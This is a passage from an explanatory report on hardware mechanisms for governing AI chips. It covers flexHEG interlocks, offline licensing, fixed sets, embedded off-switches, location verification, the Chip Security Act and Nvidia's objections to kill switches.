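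In the example, both logs end up with 2,000 for one accelerator and 1,000 for the other. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

Developers could still cheat by training up to the limit, saving the weights outside the system and loading them again as if they were fresh data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. An auditor can inspect outside data and vouch for its hash, or the interlock can accept only data whose hash is already several months old. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOPs and a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would need ten segments. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and at least 30 months, but ten segments have only nine gaps, so the delays would total 27 months, plus computing time. Honest developers would also have to wait to use new data or pay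 for an audit. The interlock could accept small amounts of unexplained data, as long as it kept a running total.

The scheme assumes that each interlock can count its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with performance counters, the chip's instructions or power use. Power use looks like a weak measure because Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy per operation varies a lot. The log can also miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. This gap matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning.

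Other rules are harder to turn into arithmetic. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip running a search for flaws in a computer system cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. A developer could also keep each model under the cap by training many modest models and combining them into one large system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance, and suggest setting lower limits to account for this workaround.

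### Who can change the rules

An update to a flexHEG device's rules would need valid signatures from k of n authorised parties, for example seven out of ten states. A state with one of the ten votes could be outvoted, since blocking a change alone would take four. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major powers to insist on being able to block changes, so their basic version gives each state in a small group a veto. The drawback is that the rules can be only as strict as the most permissive of these states will accept.

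To make owners install updates, each version would expire, perhaps after three months, and a device without a newer one would lock. But any member of the group could then shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign anything. A state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips would have a strong motive to do so. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version. But if an extension needs too few signatures, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep using the old ones in its own data centres.

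A baseline ruleset would limit the damage from all this. When a device's rules expire, it would fall back on a few permissions that nobody can revoke, such as running any computation on a small cluster, or running a model that the authorities have already approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. But there would also be no way to force owners to fix a security hole in the baseline, and Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early versions.

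Dalrymple wanted to go further and restrict the content of future rules, so that no update could ever make chips report on their owners. A permanent layer of software would have to enforce those restrictions, and it would have to be right the first time, which is the argument for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such proofs are much easier to apply to firmware and processor logic than to physical defences. But the specification itself must be right, so someone would first have to define "backdoor" or "phoning home" precisely, in a language that still allows useful rules. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for the first generations of the device, and add that governments might not agree to limit their future rules anyway.

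### Would states keep to the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to ask when it would pay to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Losing the race to develop AI is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If one side breaks the agreement, the other follows and the race begins. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
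- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that cheats first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 per cent, the agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would make such good odds very unlikely. If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which here is one in three, cheating never pays. (*Part III* gives this threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

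The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit drops from 74 to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which could make cheating more tempting. If losing is worth 0.5, the limit is 61 per cent. They defend their 10 per cent figure partly with a survey of machine learning researchers, but the model depends on what heads of government believe.

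Aarne and Petrie also use the model to compare agreements that only verify compliance with agreements that enforce it. They judge that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it deals with the risks that led to the agreement, which counts against flexHEG's more ambitious version. Under verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, so cheating first gains little. If the chips enforce the rules and one side finds a way to disable the enforcement, the other side's chips are still restricted. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of rule-breaking could bring decisive victory, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

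### Backdoors and abuse of power

The dispute over alleged backdoors, or hidden controls, in Nvidia's chips shows that foreign buyers' distrust is real. Petrie and Aarne would have experts scan randomly chosen chips to check that they match the published design. They also suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Aarne and Petrie add that rival blocs could each supply a processor and an enclosure, with one enclosure inside the other. As an example, they say this redundancy might raise overhead from 5 to 10 per cent.

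These replies are more convincing for the processor than for the enclosure. The science of physical defences is less mature, and a state that helps design an enclosure could leave it open to a particular kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that such flaws "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against". Cankaya and colleagues' gateway avoids part of this problem, but it cannot block a computation.

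Governments might also abuse the system. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off personal devices and require several states to approve every rule. They argue that verification on its own gives governments no new power to coerce, because the owner always knows what the chip is disclosing and can refuse. But a government could punish the refusal, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it might compel owners to share information. Giving each major state a veto protects those states from one another, but it gives less protection to a citizen whose own government likes the rule. Aarne and Petrie also argue that states that come to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear technology will impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEG would make it more private. That is probably true, but it only helps if those states choose flexHEG over something cruder.

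### The case for wider access

Ammann and Dalrymple make a more commercial argument in an essay for IFP. They say governments currently have to choose between spreading AI widely, which helps criminals and hostile states, and restricting it, which holds back growth and entrenches whoever already has it. Chips that could prove how people were using them would ease this choice. The US could export more of them, along with models that run only on such chips and keep their safeguards wherever they are used.

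They compare today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had been driven. A developer who could prove that a model had passed a safety test, without handing over the model, would likewise find more customers. The comparison fits voluntary claims like this one better than it fits exports, since a foreign buyer may not want a chip that the seller's government can disable.

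Ammann and Dalrymple don't expect the market to build the technology in time, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then develop into a product.

### Can anyone build it in time?

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Their own estimates make this look very unlikely for the integrated version. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that those accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, so even a start in April 2025, when the estimate appeared, would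 have meant finishing between late 2028 and early 2033.

This is why they are so interested in retrofits. They outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source guarantee processor, a way of recording the compute graph and software to check it against the rules. The estimates for these projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, deployment could take two to four years. If not, deployment has to wait for the chip designers.

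Developers have made some progress on the components. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take high-resolution power measurements, but it was far from a processor that can block a computation. Nvidia's H100 could already attest to its configuration and protect work on a single GPU, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using such features to create signed records of how a model was trained. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, had prototyped a test that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. The hope in the 2024 memo was to have compelling prototypes of the chips themselves by the end of 2025.

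Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and placed flexHEG under "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Requiring several governments to sign off on a training run got the lowest grade, "speculative". The ratings could miss unpublished progress because they rely on published work, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has worked out how much passing all of a chip's traffic through one would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne's encryption figures cover part of this slowdown, but they are estimates on paper and leave out the delay to each message. Ansari recommends aiming for the kind of tamper evidence that nuclear inspectors rely on, which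 is also the first step in Petrie and Aarne's programme.

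## How licences, fixed sets and off-switches would limit a chip's use

Most of the difficulty of FlexHEG comes from having to determine what a computation is doing before blocking it. A chip can be much simpler if it only has to check whether its owner has permission to use it, or which other chips it is working with. The US government had an immediate use for such a chip because the Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security later asked for technical ideas to support the controls.

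Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues responded to the request in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the January 2024 RAND working paper on exempting some chips from those controls. Their two candidate mechanisms were offline licensing and fixed sets.

### Offline licensing and fixed sets

Offline licensing works like a prepaid electricity meter. A regulator signs a licence that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts its work and stops when the allowance runs out. If the chip is offline, the owner can get the licence by email and carry it over on a memory stick. A stolen chip soon stops working, and a smuggler has to keep lying to the regulator to get more licences.

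Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed much the same thing in *Secure, Governable Chips*, also in January 2024, and called it "operating licences". In both versions, the chip does not check what it is computing. A licensed owner can therefore train any model, and a front company that fools the regulator will get its licences.

Fixed sets instead limit the number of chips that can work together at high speed, since each chip has fast links only to its own group. A group of 256 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs. A university or hospital could still do a lot of work with them, so an exporter might sell such a set to a customer who couldn't otherwise have the chips.

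But 256 H100s can do about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs in three months, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A buyer with many sets could also run a finished model on all of them at once, since separate copies of a model need to exchange very little data. The part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts at a task could be split across sets for the same reason. Fixed sets would therefore slow the training of the largest models far more than their use, and better methods for training over slow connections would reduce that slowdown.

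*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank CNAS, recommended that the Commerce Department encourage chipmakers to build in such limits by defining a set of security and governance features and promising not to apply new restrictions to exported hardware that has them.

### A licence delivered by firmware

Aarne and colleagues expected licensing built into new hardware to take two to four years. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, looked for something faster, which manufacturers could send to chips they had already sold. The chip would follow four steps:

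1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, and have the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It subtracts clock cycles from the meter as it works. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

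Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because every chip can count them and they track running time closely. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for six to eight days at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second.

Petrie estimated that licensing would take three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and a year for deployment. Nvidia's documents indicate that the H100 already refuses firmware without the right signature and can refuse to go back to an older version. The chip also needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests using the tiny fuses that already record the firmware version, but there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit and the chip has 100, a licence must last about 18 days on average to cover a five-year life. Turning the chip off makes this worse,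 because any unused allowance is lost. Longer licences save bits, but a regulator who wants to stop a chip then has to wait longer.

Owners might also stockpile licences. Petrie proposes that regulators issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its old ones. Other attacks target the meter itself, and he concedes that physical tampering is hard to prevent in general. If the manufacturer signs a faulty firmware version, owners who keep their chips on that version can exploit the fault indefinitely. He hopes these attacks would be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

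The weakest point is getting owners to install the firmware update. Petrie suggests that governments compel them to, or that those who refuse lose their warranty or favourable treatment in future purchases. These measures give a cloud company good reason to comply, but someone with a smuggled H100 has no warranty to lose and will keep the old firmware if it works. So the firmware licence is much better at controlling chips that haven't been sold yet.

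### Ten thousand off-switches

A chip with only one licence check has only one check for an attacker to break. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of separate checks across the chip. Each sits in a "security block", a small circuit that also does a simple but essential job, such as addition or sending data left or right.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authorising body. That body signs a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation then uses up a little of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The chip needs regular permission to keep working because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected.

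The blocks take up very little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors.

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this is 0.5 per cent of the chip. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell, with 208 billion, it would be about 0.2 per cent.

Petrie's design would require an attacker to disable all 10,000 security blocks on a chip without damaging it, whereas in computer security a single successful attack is usually enough. If each attempt had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance of disabling every block would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Petrie would put the security transistors right beside the ones doing essential work, so that a slip with an ion beam would ruin the chip.

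Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get round every block and in another that they must disable the majority. An attack that works on each block with 99.9 per cent reliability would easily disable a majority, but it could still miss some. The difference matters because chips can work with parts missing. Nvidia sells H100s with some of their processing cores switched off, and an attacker might try to do the same with the parts that remain locked. Petrie wants auditors to check that several blocks guard every path through the chip. This would help, but nobody can judge how much until there is a layout to check.

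The other big assumption is that the blocks fail independently. A flaw in their shared design or a stolen signing key would open all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know half the bits and need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge the next one, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second. To guard against key theft, he proposes that several parties sign each licence, as in flexHEG, and that different batches of chips use different keys.

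Destroying the keys would be as bad as stealing them, because every chip that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places. A broken connection to the authorising body could also halt legitimate work, so he would make licences last for days.

The design is mainly meant to stop a secret, non-state, billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats defending against a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal. Those priorities suit export controls poorly, because China is the buyer that most worries the US government. The off-switch also wouldn't affect chips already in use or stop a licensed owner from training something dangerous. It is still only a proposal, and chip designers would have to build it into a future product.

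Air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to the outside world, may object to sending out any data. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes. But 10,000 random numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes, so his figure fits a chip with about 600 blocks. Either amount is tiny next to a model's weights, though a cautious operator would still want to know what the data contained.

### Reporting instead of locking

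The 2025 research agenda by O'Gara, Kulp, Petrie and several hardware-security academics focuses more on what chips can report than on shutting them down. The researchers most want to verify how much compute a training run used, how the cluster was configured and where it is located. Signed reports of these facts would keep the model, data and code private, which makes companies more likely to accept them. The researchers leave two problems open: how to make the reports hard to forge and how to make them work across a large cluster.

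Location is the simplest of these properties and has attracted by far the most political interest. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it could help honest owners too, by letting them show that their chips haven't gone to a prohibited buyer. The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back, and the server times the reply:

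maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, they would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device close to the server.

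A slow reply proves little, because ordinary networks are slower than light and sometimes congested. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips. If a chip never goes online, it sends no reply, and the regulator knows only that the chip is missing. The regulator then has to send an inspector or withhold a licence.

Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that developers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100 chips.

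### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed chips as a physicist, at first planned a bill that, according to Reuters, would direct regulators to write rules for checking where chips were and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The second measure is close to offline licensing.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other House members from both parties introduced in May 2025, dropped the lock. It would require companies to add location verification to AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

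A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the mechanism can be physical and that periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Commerce would therefore decide whether chips must report their location. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, also objects that the inspections need only be periodic, not random. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why Shavit made his snapshots random.

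The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also argued that the technology should first be validated at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that this is a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. That seems right, but a demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how often a system covering millions of chips would wrongly flag an honest owner, and a year is a short time to find out.

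Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives were much less doubtful in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The account therefore rests on Foster's memory, though the company's later actions make it easier to believe.

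In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. A year later, it said that cloud providers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products for government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company could stop it alone. Nvidia will find it hard to keep calling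 location tracking infeasible now that it requires these customers to use it.

In July lawmakers moved to add the Act to the annual defence bill along with two other measures aimed at China, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures. The Act was not yet law, and its wording could still change because Congress had not released the final text. Nvidia had lobbied a different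 chip measure out of the previous year's defence bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia has opposed locks much more strongly than tracking. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors. He said that a hidden or permanent control is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states will eventually find, and that customers will stop trusting American hardware that contains one. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s attempt by the US government to gain access to encrypted calls, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. He did not object to tools for monitoring or remotely wiping a device, as long as the owner chooses to use them.

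A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode suggests that a proposal in Washington can reduce trust in an American company abroad even before the proposed features are built.

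The designs above are not backdoors in the usual sense, because the owner would know about the lock and Petrie's off-switch waits for a licence instead of responding to a remote command. Its main type of block stores only public keys, so there is no secret on the chip to steal. As with flexHEG, experts would check a sample of finished chips against the design. Petrie's security goals include stopping anyone from using the blocks to steal data or shut out legitimate users, so he in effect accepts that Reber has identified a real danger.

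These precautions address secrecy and bad engineering, but not a foreign buyer's worry that Washington could decline to renew the licence. Requiring the buyer's own government to sign each licence too might work for a treaty between rivals, but not for an export control aimed at China. A Chinese regulator with a veto would never let the US switch off Chinese chips, and without that veto Chinese buyers have good reason to buy their chips elsewhere.
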